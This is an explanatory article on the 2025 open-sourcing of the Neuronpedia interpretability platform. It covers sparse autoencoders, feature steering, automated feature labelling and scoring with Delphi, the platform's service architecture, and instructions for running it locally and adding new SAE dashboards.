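# The 2025 open-sourcing of the Neuronpedia interpretability platform

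## Neuronpedia before its code was public, 2023 to early 2025

Neuronpedia is a website and a set of services for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. It shows what a language model's internal features respond to, gives them short labels, and lets users strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's writing changes. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, began it in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on one small model. On 31 March 2025, Lin and Decode Research, the non-profit that operates the site, published its code and more than four terabytes of data. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

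### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers. For each token, a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream passes through all the layers, and each layer adds its results to it.

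Each layer also contains neurons, single units that each output one number. Studying a model one neuron at a time works badly because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. On Neuronpedia, for example, the page for the first neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has two machine-written labels. One describes words for personal names or locations, and the other describes mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals.

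The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction that spans several neurons, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. A 768-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps interference between concepts low. A feature, also called a latent, is such a direction, and ideally it stands for one recognisable concept.

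To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. The encoder takes the activations $\mathbf{x}$ for one token and computes a strength $s_i$ for each feature $i$:

$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

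ReLU turns every negative result into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features that are on:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $F$ is the number of features, normally much larger than the length of $\mathbf{x}$. The SAE learns these directions, the encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ in training, which minimises the sum of two quantities, averaged over many tokens:

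$$\text{loss} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(s_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + s_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The second term includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

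Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Steering and automatic labels

Once a feature has a direction, a user can push the model along it. This is steering. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with a feature for cats: they raise its strength in the encoder's output, run the decoder, and put the result back into the model in place of the original activations. Because the decoder is a plain sum, raising $s_i$ by an amount $\alpha$ shifts the reconstruction by exactly $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The same push therefore works without the round trip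 through the SAE:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

This version also keeps whatever part of $\mathbf{x}$ the SAE failed to rebuild. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept.

An SAE's features come without labels, and nobody can read through tens of thousands of them by hand. Auto-interp uses a language model to label them. Neuronpedia adopted its method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the three steps. First, GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a neuron based on texts and the neuron's activations on them. Second, it uses only that explanation to simulate how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Third, the explanation is scored by how well the simulated activations match the real ones.

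OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model, and conceded that the vast majority scored poorly. Only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Even those deserve some suspicion, because *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that the explanations GPT-4 rated highest, covering 0.6% of neurons, were far from faithful as predictions of when the neurons fire.

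SAE features generally get better labels than neurons do, but a feature with a sensible label may not be a unit that the model itself uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B model while holding one part of each SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic tests of how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also came close to the fully trained SAEs on reconstruction and matched them on editing the model's behaviour. In a separate test on artificial data, where the true features were known, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind has since given fundamental SAE research lower priority, though it still publishes SAEs as tools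 for other researchers.

### A feature dashboard

Neuronpedia gives every feature its own page, called a dashboard. One such feature is `gpt2-small@10-res-jb:16899`, which Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, found with an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. The identifier gives the model, the SAE and the feature's number, in the order set out in Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. Neuronpedia calls `10-res-jb`, the SAE at layer 10, a source. It calls `res-jb`, the family of Bloom's residual-stream SAEs across all layers, a source set.

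This feature's page on Neuronpedia has two labels at the top. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated "mentions of cats or similar words related to cats", and GPT-4o mini generated a very similar one. The activation density is 0.025%, so the feature activates on about one token in 4,000. The page also lists the output tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises or lowers most. It most raises "aclysm" (by 1.62), "heter" (1.38) and "apult" (1.33), with "alogue", "alyst" and "fish" further down the list.

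These are endings of words that begin with "cat", such as cataclysm, catheter, catapult and catalogue. The feature seems to be at least as much about continuing a string of letters as about the animal, but neither label mentions the letters. The labelling model is given texts on which a feature fires, and "cats" is a reasonable label based on those alone. For another feature in the same source, the labels fit the promoted tokens better. They describe negation and the word "not", and Neuronpedia lists "advisable", "acceptable" and "necessarily" among the tokens the feature promotes.

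Most dashboards also show the texts that activate the feature most, and a box where users can type their own sentence to see whether the feature responds. Lin tried out this box in early 2024 in *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, a tour of an SAE that OpenAI had released for GPT-2 Small. He first searched for "red" and found a feature that fired on those three letters wherever they occurred, including inside "Credentials". He then searched for "My favorite color is red." and found a better feature, which still fired, though more weakly, when he replaced "red" with "crimson". The best neuron he could find was for colours in general.

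Lin also found a feature whose twenty top texts all contained "love", so GPT-4 had labelled it accordingly. The feature responded to "hate" but not at all to "like".

### From reference site to game

After Lin left a privacy start-up he had founded, the careers charity 80,000 Hours put him in touch with William Saunders, a researcher at OpenAI, who advised him informally. Saunders had devised the simulation and scoring method behind auto-interp, according to the credits in the paper by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Neuronpedia's code repository to 21 June 2023.

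The first version was a plain reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin built it from OpenAI's data and code and from material on Neuroscope, a site by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that shows the texts that most activate each neuron in a range of models. Within about three weeks he had turned it into a game. GPT-4's explanations of neurons were mostly poor, and he hoped that players would write better ones, which could then be used to train models specialised in explaining neurons.

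Neuronpedia grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, a leaderboard and an item shop. In one mode, players looked at the texts that most activated a neuron and proposed an explanation. In another, called Dig, they checked explanations and earned "Bones" to spend on items such as hats. OpenAI's simulator scored each proposed explanation against the top activating texts known at the time. Each score cost about 24 cents, which Lin at first paid himself. He limited players to three new explanations a day, then raised the limit to ten.

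During the beta period, players submitted more than 3,000 explanations, over half of which outscored GPT-4's. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that by the end there were more than 10,000, half of which outscored GPT-4's. Lin's earlier update on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, gives about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 checks, but does not separate player-written from machine-written explanations.

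Players who beat GPT-4 were beating a low baseline, as judged by an imperfect scorer. Lin said the scorer handled context poorly. If a neuron fired on "cat" only after a colour word, as in "blue cat" or "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" would often score higher than the correct one. Players noticed this too, and in a comment preserved on Neuronpedia, one complained of "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". Nanda and others had also warned Lin from the outset about a deeper problem, that many neurons have no single meaning for even a good player to find.

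### The turn to research tools

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way around that difficulty, and Lin began adding their features to the game in 2023. When Bloom published his SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Lin generated data for the first 3,000 or so features in each of the 12 layers and put them online before writing to Bloom to say he hoped he didn't mind. The two went on to upload the complete set of about 295,000 feature dashboards, many times the number of features players had explained since the game began.

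Under Bloom's direction, Neuronpedia retired the game in early 2024 and turned to supporting researchers. Lin later said the game was interesting but served "one facet of a specific research question". The new plan was modeled on shared databases in biology. Researchers would provide SAEs they had trained, and Neuronpedia would do the laborious work of generating and storing the dashboards and running servers for live tests. Lin and Bloom said they did not know which functions would be useful, and they expected to build quickly and discard some of what they built.

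In March 2024 Neuronpedia opened what it calls the world's first interpretability API, which let other programs request its data and functions directly. In the basic version, users could add a few characters to a feature's web address to get the contents of its dashboard in machine-readable form. Lin asked one early user not to make 100,000 of these requests in a loop, and offered a copy of the data instead.

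Austin Chen of Manifund gave Lin $2,500 in 2023 as a retroactive reward for a working demo, and Lin had a separate grant of $25,000. That money had run out by 9 February 2024, and Lin was again paying the bills himself while working more than 70 hours a week. He was asking for $250,000 to cover a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced technology, then agreed to fund one year. In 2025 Lin also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI safety fund AISTOF and OpenAI's Superalignment team for their contributions.

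Decode Research, the organisation around the site, took shape at the same time. It consisted of Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges. Nanda noted in Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects* that Tigges had since left. Besides Neuronpedia, the organisation maintains SAELens, a Python library for training and loading SAEs. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Lin as the site's primary contributor and Ashgro Inc as its fiscal sponsor, an established body that receives donations on a project's behalf.

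In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, with an interactive demo by Neuronpedia. According to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Decode planned 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, each with an automatic label, and applied for a grant to cover only the computing. Nanda had suggested the application and expected to pay for at least part of the computing.

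### Why the code waited until 2025

The code stayed private throughout this period. Lin gives mostly practical reasons. Preparing an application like this for publication takes a lot of work to make the code secure, compatible with older versions and easy to extend. Neuronpedia's database schema, which defines what the site stores and how the data is related, was also changing significantly from week to week, as was its architecture. Anyone running a copy would have had to keep up with every change.

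Keeping the code private took up more time as collaborations increased, because Decode's few engineers had to build each research group's method into the site and then check the result with the group. If the code were public, researchers could write the technical part themselves and leave the interface and scaling to Decode. Around the end of January 2025, the team decided that this mattered more than the next round of new functions. It put most major changes on hold and spent two months restructuring, cleaning up and documenting the code.

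## What was released on 31 March 2025 and how the parts work together

Neuronpedia published its code on GitHub as `hijohnnylin/neuronpedia` and put all its public data online for anyone to download. According to Lin, the data took up more than four terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million features, 50 million explanations (labels written by people or language models) and three billion activations. That is an average of about 50 activations per feature. Many features had no label, since there were fewer labels than features and some features had two.

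Decode's donation page, *Open Source Interpretability Platform and Tools*, describes the data as MIT-licensed, like the code. The release did not include the language models, which Neuronpedia's servers load from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### What the release was for

Lin said he aimed to speed up research on how AI models work internally, so that people have a better chance of aligning powerful models when they arrive. He thought that raising the probability of a good outcome by even 0.01% would save a great many lives in expectation.

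The release let people run their own copy of Neuronpedia, publicly or privately. A researcher who had trained new SAEs could load them into a local database and get dashboards, search, steering and an API for them. People could also fork the code, creating a separate version to change as they liked. Lin had start-ups in mind as well as research projects. His team had already made a few changes to the steering page to create a prototype for red-teaming, which means provoking a model into bad behaviour to find its weaknesses.

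Lin also wanted outsiders to contribute code to the hosted site, where it would be available to every user. When Neuronpedia added AxBench, a Stanford benchmark of steering methods, all users gained a way to search "concepts", an alternative to SAE features. Researchers would also be able to share data. They would export activations, labels and metadata with a supplied tool, the Neuronpedia team would upload them to the public store, and anyone running a copy could import them. Lin marked this last part as unfinished.

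Lin wrote that the biggest risk was that the code was too poorly documented or structured for people to use. The team still had to write tests for all the services and make it obvious where a developer should add a new visualisation. In the near term, he expected his team to keep doing most of the work in each collaboration.

### The four services

The README of Neuronpedia (2023) lists four services, including a webapp and a database. The webapp, built with the website frameworks Next.js and React, serves both the pages and the API, so browsers and researchers' scripts send their requests to the same service. The database runs on the open-source program Postgres and stores features, activations, labels, user accounts and lists.

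The inference server, written in Python with the machine-learning library PyTorch, loads a model and its SAEs. It steers the model, tests whether a feature responds to a sentence, and finds the features that respond most to a text. Each model needs its own instance of this server. The hosted site's models now run on a newer engine, interp-engine, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*. The autointerp server, also in Python, writes and scores labels. A copy of Neuronpedia used only to browse existing dashboards needs just the webapp and the database, not the Python servers.

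The repository has four main directories. Most of the code is in `apps`, which holds the webapp, the inference server and the autointerp server. The team later added a server for attribution graphs to the same directory. The `schemas` directory describes the requests that the Python servers accept, and `packages` contains code generated from those descriptions. The `utils` directory holds scripts for offline jobs, such as labelling features in bulk, generating dashboards and exporting data. An early fork of Neuronpedia is 73% TypeScript, the language of the webapp, and 24% Python, which suggests that far more of the code displays and organises results than runs models.

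### Steering a feature, from browser to answer

On the steering page, a user picks a model and a feature, sets a strength with a slider and types a message, and the browser sends these choices to the webapp. A program can send the same kind of request to the webapp's address `/api/steer`. *Steering*, a page in Neuronpedia's current documentation, gives an example that uses the prompt "The most iconic structure on Earth is" and the model Gemma 2 2B. The example steers with feature 3124 from `20-gemmascope-res-16k`, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 20, and sets the strength to 38.5 and the multiplier to 4. Other fields limit the answer to 48 tokens and control its randomness, and one sets a seed so that the user can get the same output again.

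The webapp passes the request to the inference server that has Gemma 2 2B loaded. A secret key in the request's header keeps strangers from using that server directly. The server takes the direction $\mathbf{d}$ of feature 3124 from the SAE and adds it to the model's activations at layer 20 while the model writes:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + 4 \times 38.5\,\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{x} + 154\,\mathbf{d}$$

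It also generates an answer without the added direction and returns both answers to the webapp, which shows them side by side. The hosted site then stores the result in the database. Anyone who reloads the page or opens a shared link gets the stored copy, which needs no GPU. Neuronpedia estimates that this saves about ten seconds. The site does not store one-off tests of a feature on a sentence, because they use little GPU time.

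Simple addition pushes the model by the same amount however strongly the concept is already present. The documentation now offers two alternatives. One, called orthogonal decomposition, splits the activations into a part along the feature's direction and a part at right angles to it, and multiplies only the first by the strength $s$. With $\mathbf{u}$ as the direction scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u} + s\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

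In one steering method, a strength of 0 removes the concept and a strength of 1 changes nothing. Another, projection cap, reduces $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ to $s$ if it exceeds $s$, and otherwise leaves the activations unchanged. The hosted site allows 240 steering requests an hour.

### Searching labels by meaning

A search for "cat" should also find features labelled "feline" or "tabby", which matching letters would miss. The webapp therefore uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

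When a user types "cat", the webapp sends the word to OpenAI's embedding service. OpenAI's model `text-embedding-3-large` returns 256 numbers. The webapp compares these with the embeddings of the labels and lists the features whose labels are closest in meaning. A common measure of closeness between a query $\mathbf{q}$ and a label $\mathbf{l}$ is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists and ignores their lengths:

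$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{l}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{l}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{l}\|}$$

At four bytes per number, embeddings of this size for 50 million labels take up about 51 gigabytes.

Anyone running their own copy therefore needs an OpenAI API key for this search, which returns no results without one. Switching to another company's embedding model would require a new key and also new embeddings for all the labels, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

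The search also depends on accurate labels. The cat feature described earlier promotes the endings of words such as "catapult", but both its labels mention only cats. Someone looking for a feature that completes words beginning with "cat" would probably miss it. For such cases, Neuronpedia has a second search, in which the inference server runs the user's text through the model to find the features that respond most strongly. This search needs no labels or OpenAI key, but the model must be loaded. Neuronpedia now offers both searches over more than 50 million features and other vectors.

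### How Delphi writes a label

The autointerp server generates new labels using Delphi, an open-source library from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Delphi has its own permissive licence, Apache 2.0. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues explain how it works in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and test it, mainly on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They also released labels for several sets of Gemma and Llama SAEs with Neuronpedia.

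Delphi first runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text, 10 million tokens in the paper, and records where each feature activates. This sample can miss rare features. In a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated, so Delphi had no examples to base their labels on.

It then cuts out short passages around the activations and divides them into one set for writing the label and another for testing it, according to the library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*. In the paper, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote the labels. It received 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with double angle brackets marking the tokens on which the feature was active and a list of activation strengths after each passage. The instructions were to write one short description of what the passages had in common.

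The prompt includes a worked example in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million features. Asking Llama to reason step by step before giving a label made labelling much slower and barely improved the scores. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, did not score much higher either.

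The choice of passages mattered more. One feature responded most strongly to the word "buffer". Given only the passages with the strongest activations, Llama generated a label about things that separate or protect. Given passages from the whole range of activations, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the label's accuracy in one of Delphi's tests rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider range made the label worse. The strongest passages were clearly about food and leftovers, and the label based on them scored 0.89. The label based on the whole range vaguely described prepositions and articles and scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

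### How Delphi tests a label

The Neuronpedia game scored explanations with OpenAI's simulation method, which researchers normally run only on texts where the feature is active. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" gets a high score because the test never includes a text such as "the bus stop". Lin made the same complaint, using the example of "cat" after a colour word.

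Delphi treats a label as a rule for telling texts that activate a feature from texts that do not, and most of its scorers test the label on both kinds. The detection test measures whether the label identifies the right kind of text. A language model reads the label and five texts, and answers 1 for each text in which the feature should be active somewhere and 0 for each of the others. The fuzzing test measures whether the label identifies the right words within a text. Some tokens in each text are in brackets, and the model uses the label to judge whether the right ones are bracketed.

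The embedding scorer works much like Neuronpedia's label search. It turns the label and the texts into embeddings and checks whether the activating texts are closer to the label. The surprisal scorer uses a language model's own predictions. For each text $x$ it measures how much more probable the text becomes when the model has read the label $z$ instead of the stock phrase $\tilde{z}$, "Various unrelated sentences":

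$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

A good label should raise this value more for activating texts than for others. Both these scorers calculate the chance that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scorers' costs using 100 texts per feature, with Llama 70B as the scoring model for scorers that needed one. They also had people rate 81 labels and checked how well each scorer's ranking agreed with the human ranking.

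| Scorer | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores matched human judgments more closely than simulation scores did, at a fifth of the cost or less, but fuzzing can still mislead when used alone. One label, which described verbs that connect a subject with further details about it, often in formal writing, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could recognise the marked verbs, such as "is", but could not predict which of the many sentences containing "is" would activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one scorer.

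In the paper, labels for a trained SAE had median scores of around 0.75 on both fuzzing and detection, compared with about 0.55 for labels for an SAE with random weights and 0.51 for labels assigned to features at random. Even the score for trained SAEs may overstate the labels' quality, because most features are active on fewer than one token in a thousand. A randomly chosen non-activating text will rarely contain the word "stop", so it cannot show that a label is too broad. Delphi now has an option to make the test harder by using non-activating texts that are similar in meaning to the activating ones.

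Some features cannot be labeled from input texts. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it show no simple pattern. They propose labeling such features by steering the model and describing how its output changes. When they tested this, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on average than features with high ones.

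### Schemas and replaceable parts

The webapp is written in TypeScript and the servers behind it in Python, so they need an agreed format for requests and replies, which OpenAPI schemas define. A schema is a text file that lists every request a server accepts, the fields in each request and the form of the reply. In version 1.9.0, Neuronpedia's schema for the inference server has 12 kinds of request. Seven are for activations and two are for steering. The other three are for splitting text into tokens, fetching a feature's vector, and finding features with similar vectors.

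A generator program turns the schema into Python and TypeScript clients, which are libraries that let a programmer call the server like an ordinary function. Because both clients come from the same file, they cannot become inconsistent with each other, as two handwritten libraries might. Neuronpedia publishes both clients as version 1.9.1. The Neuronpedia autointerp server also has a Python client. To add a function, a developer changes the schema, regenerates the clients, and then edits the server and the webapp.

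This also lets developers replace one service and keep the rest. A laboratory with its own faster system for running models could connect it to Neuronpedia's webapp without changing the dashboards, database or labelling, provided that the system accepts requests and sends replies in the format set out in `inference-server.yaml`. If the system used a different format, the laboratory's developers could change the webapp's calls to the inference server, which are together in one directory.

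Following the schemas does not guarantee that a replacement server will work correctly. OpenAPI does not officially support streaming, in which a server sends an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. Neuronpedia's developers try to define a schema for streamed replies anyway, but a replacement server could follow the rest of the file and still send the pieces in a form the webapp cannot read. The schemas also specify only the form of a reply. A server that steered at the wrong layer would still return valid text, so anyone replacing the inference server would need to compare its results with the original's.

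Lin's example of reuse is Steerify, a new steering app that replaces the webapp but still runs on Neuronpedia's inference server. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, built it from a single prompt and, according to Lin, without intervention or fixes. The repository includes the prompt and files that give Cursor, an AI coding tool, background on the code. Steerify was a fairly easy test, since the server could already steer models and the agent only had to build a new interface for it. A new interpretability method would usually need changes to the schema, the server and the webapp.

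## Running Neuronpedia on one's own computer and adding new data

At release, Lin offered two ways to try the code without installing all of it. A "Deploy" button set up a custom copy on Vercel, a web application hosting company, in what Lin called "a few clicks". A public demo environment provided a database and inference servers that other people's copies could connect to. By 4 March 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) had dropped both options from its README, and the set-up instructions began with a local database.

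Users can install only the parts of the system they need. The options below come from the README as of April 2026. Each server adds to the webapp and database but can also run alone.

| Part | What it allows | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Webapp and database | Browsing imported dashboards | An OpenAI key to search labels |
| Inference server | Testing and steering features | Enough memory for the model and its SAEs |
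| Autointerp server | Writing and scoring labels | An Nvidia GPU for one of the scorers |
| Graph server | Making attribution graphs, which show how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt | A Hugging Face account with access to Gemma 2 2B |

### From an empty database to a tested feature

Neuronpedia's README uses Joseph Bloom's SAE for layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the source `10-res-jb`, as its example. The user first downloads the code and runs two commands:

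```
make webapp-localhost-build
make webapp-localhost-run
```

The first command builds the webapp as a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The second starts the container and connects it to a local database. The user can then open the site in a browser at `localhost:3000`, an address on their own computer.

The database starts empty. To fill it, the user opens the admin panel at `localhost:3000/admin`, finds `gpt2-small`, expands `res-jb` and clicks "Download" next to `10-res-jb`. This can take up to an hour, depending on the connection and the processor. The user can then browse dashboards for the source's 24,576 features locally, including the cat feature described earlier.

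Testing a feature on a new sentence requires an inference server. The user installs Poetry, a program that manages Python packages, and then runs `make inference-localhost-install` and `make inference-localhost-build`. Computers with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs, have their own version of the build command. An optional setting makes the server reuse model files that the user has already downloaded from Hugging Face. One more command starts the server:

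```
make inference-localhost-dev MODEL_SOURCESET=gpt2-small.res-jb
```

The server is ready when `Initialized: True` appears, which takes longest the first time.

Feature 16928 in this source is a good one to test because it has two different labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "download-related activities or instructions", while GPT-4o mini described it as the word "download" and its variations. A user could type "Download the file" into the test box, then "Save a copy of the file to your computer". If the feature activated only on the first sentence, that would support GPT-4o mini's narrower label.

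The inference server runs each sentence through GPT-2 Small and applies the encoder formula given earlier to the layer 10 activations to compute the feature's strength on each token.

A researcher with hundreds of sentences to test can call the server from Python instead of using the browser. The server's default password is `public`, so anyone who makes the server reachable from outside their own computer should change the password first.

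### How the server finds the right SAE

The name `gpt2-small.res-jb` in the start command refers to a configuration file with two main settings. `MODEL_ID` is the model's name in TransformerLens, a Python library that runs language models and gives access to their activations. `SAE_SETS` lists the source sets to load, in this case only `res-jb`.

A SAELens file called `pretrained_saes.yaml` gives the location of the SAE's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which neither setting includes. Each entry lists the Hugging Face repository that holds an SAE, its path in that repository and the matching Neuronpedia name. The server can therefore use `gpt2-small` and `res-jb` to find the SAELens release `gpt2-small-res-jb`, which contains Bloom's SAEs. SAELens needs only the release name and the SAE's ID to load one of them.

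The ID also shows where in the model the SAE reads activations. The SAE for layer 6 has the ID `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`, which means it reads the residual stream just before layer 6. A newer set for Gemma 2 2B also has `res`, for residual stream, in its name, but its IDs end in `hook_resid_post` because those SAEs read the stream after the layer. Someone who relied only on the Neuronpedia names to match SAEs to layers could easily feed an SAE the wrong activations. The SAE would still return numbers, but they would not be the feature strengths it learned to compute.

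Neuronpedia supplies three ready-made configurations. Two are for GPT-2 Small and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The third is for a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned by the Chinese company DeepSeek. TransformerLens does not officially support this version, so the configuration names the original Llama as the model and substitutes DeepSeek's weights. The same approach should work for other fine-tuned versions of supported models, but probably not for a model with a new architecture.

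By January 2026 the hosted site was running several newer models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, through a different library called nnsight, as Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. Three months later, the README's instructions for local inference still relied on TransformerLens names, and instructions for loading an SAE that is missing from the SAELens list were only a to-do item.

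### Hardware and software limits

Neuronpedia recommends at least 16 GB of memory, but GPT-2 Small needs far less. At four bytes per weight, the model takes up about 0.5 GB and the 12 SAEs in `res-jb` about 1.8 GB. The DeepSeek configuration's eight billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 16 GB before the server loads any SAEs. For larger models, the hosted site's newer engine includes a calculator that suggests a suitable GPU, as Lin (2026) describes in *Introducing*.

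Neuronpedia supports only one local inference server at a time, on the assumption that few people will run several models on one machine. To compare a prompt in GPT-2 Small and Gemma, a user has to stop one server and start another. Developers who edit the server's code have to restart it to see the effect, unless they turn on automatic reloading, which is off by default because every reload loads the model and all its SAEs again.

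The developers wrote and tested the instructions on macOS 15, and users of Windows or Linux may have to adapt the commands. The embedding scorer, the cheapest that Paulo and colleagues priced, uses a model that Neuronpedia supports only on CUDA, so the scorer does not work on a Mac or on a CPU.

Importing data is the least reliable step. If the connection drops, the import cannot resume, and the user has to click "re-sync" to download the whole source again. The admin panel also does not check whether all the data arrived. This could mislead a researcher, since a feature that doesn't appear in a local search may just not have been downloaded. Neuronpedia advises starting with a single source, which makes it easier to check that everything has arrived.

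### Making dashboards for a new SAE

Importing works only for sources that already have dashboards. A researcher with a new SAE has to make the dashboards. The README lists ten steps for doing this, under a heading marked "under construction".

The example is a set of Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by David Chanin, who develops SAELens. Each SAE has 32,768 features. A Matryoshka SAE keeps its features in a fixed order and is trained on the sum of several losses, each computed using only the features up to a certain point in that order, so the first features have to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves.

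The researcher first uploads the SAE to Hugging Face in a format that SAELens can read. They then download the SAELens code and add an entry for the SAE to `pretrained_saes.yaml`, listing the model, repository, path and the name it will have on Neuronpedia. They also download SAEDashboard, Decode's tool for generating dashboards, and make it use their edited copy of SAELens, because the published version does not include an entry for the new SAE. According to SAEDashboard, the tool extends an earlier visualiser by Callum McDougall and was originally meant to replicate Anthropic's feature pages.

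SAEDashboard then runs the model on a large body of text and records where each feature activates. The README's settings use 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each:

$$24{,}576 \times 128 = 3{,}145{,}728 \text{ tokens}$$

The tool processes the features in batches of 128, which makes

$$32{,}768 \div 128 = 256 \text{ batches}$$

The batches keep memory use manageable. Storing the strength of every feature on every token at once would take about 412 GB at four bytes per number, while one batch needs about 1.6 GB. According to the README, each SAE takes an estimated 30 minutes to a few hours, depending on the hardware and model size. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so one SAE per layer would take at least 13 hours on a single machine.

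Three million tokens are enough for features of ordinary frequency. A feature as common as the cat feature, which is active on 0.025% of tokens, would activate about 790 times. One that is active on one token in a million would activate only about three times, which is very little to base a label on. Neuronpedia used the same number and length of passages for at least some of its own Llama 3.1 8B dashboards. For a more recent set of dashboards for Gemma 3 27B, it used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens. That is 39 times as much text, and would include about 120 examples of the one-in-a-million feature.

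For the text, the README recommends the dataset the model was trained on, because a feature for legal language, for example, will look inactive in a collection without legal texts. The example uses the Pile, a large public collection, without its copyrighted parts.

Once SAEDashboard has finished, the researcher runs a script that converts its output into Neuronpedia's format. Researchers cannot upload the converted files to Neuronpedia's public Amazon S3 storage themselves, so they have to email Lin. Once the files are there, the researcher imports them into a local copy through the admin panel, just like `10-res-jb`. Labelling features in bulk is a separate step, for which the README recommends Delphi or a script that uses OpenAI's older method.

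Researchers who only want their SAEs on the hosted site can leave most of this work to Neuronpedia. They fill in a short form and get a reply within 72 hours, according to Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs*, which calls the process "somewhat manual" and says an automatic one is coming soon. Someone with just one direction to share, such as a steering vector, can skip the pipeline and upload it as a list of numbers through Neuronpedia's Python library. The hosted site then creates a dashboard for it.

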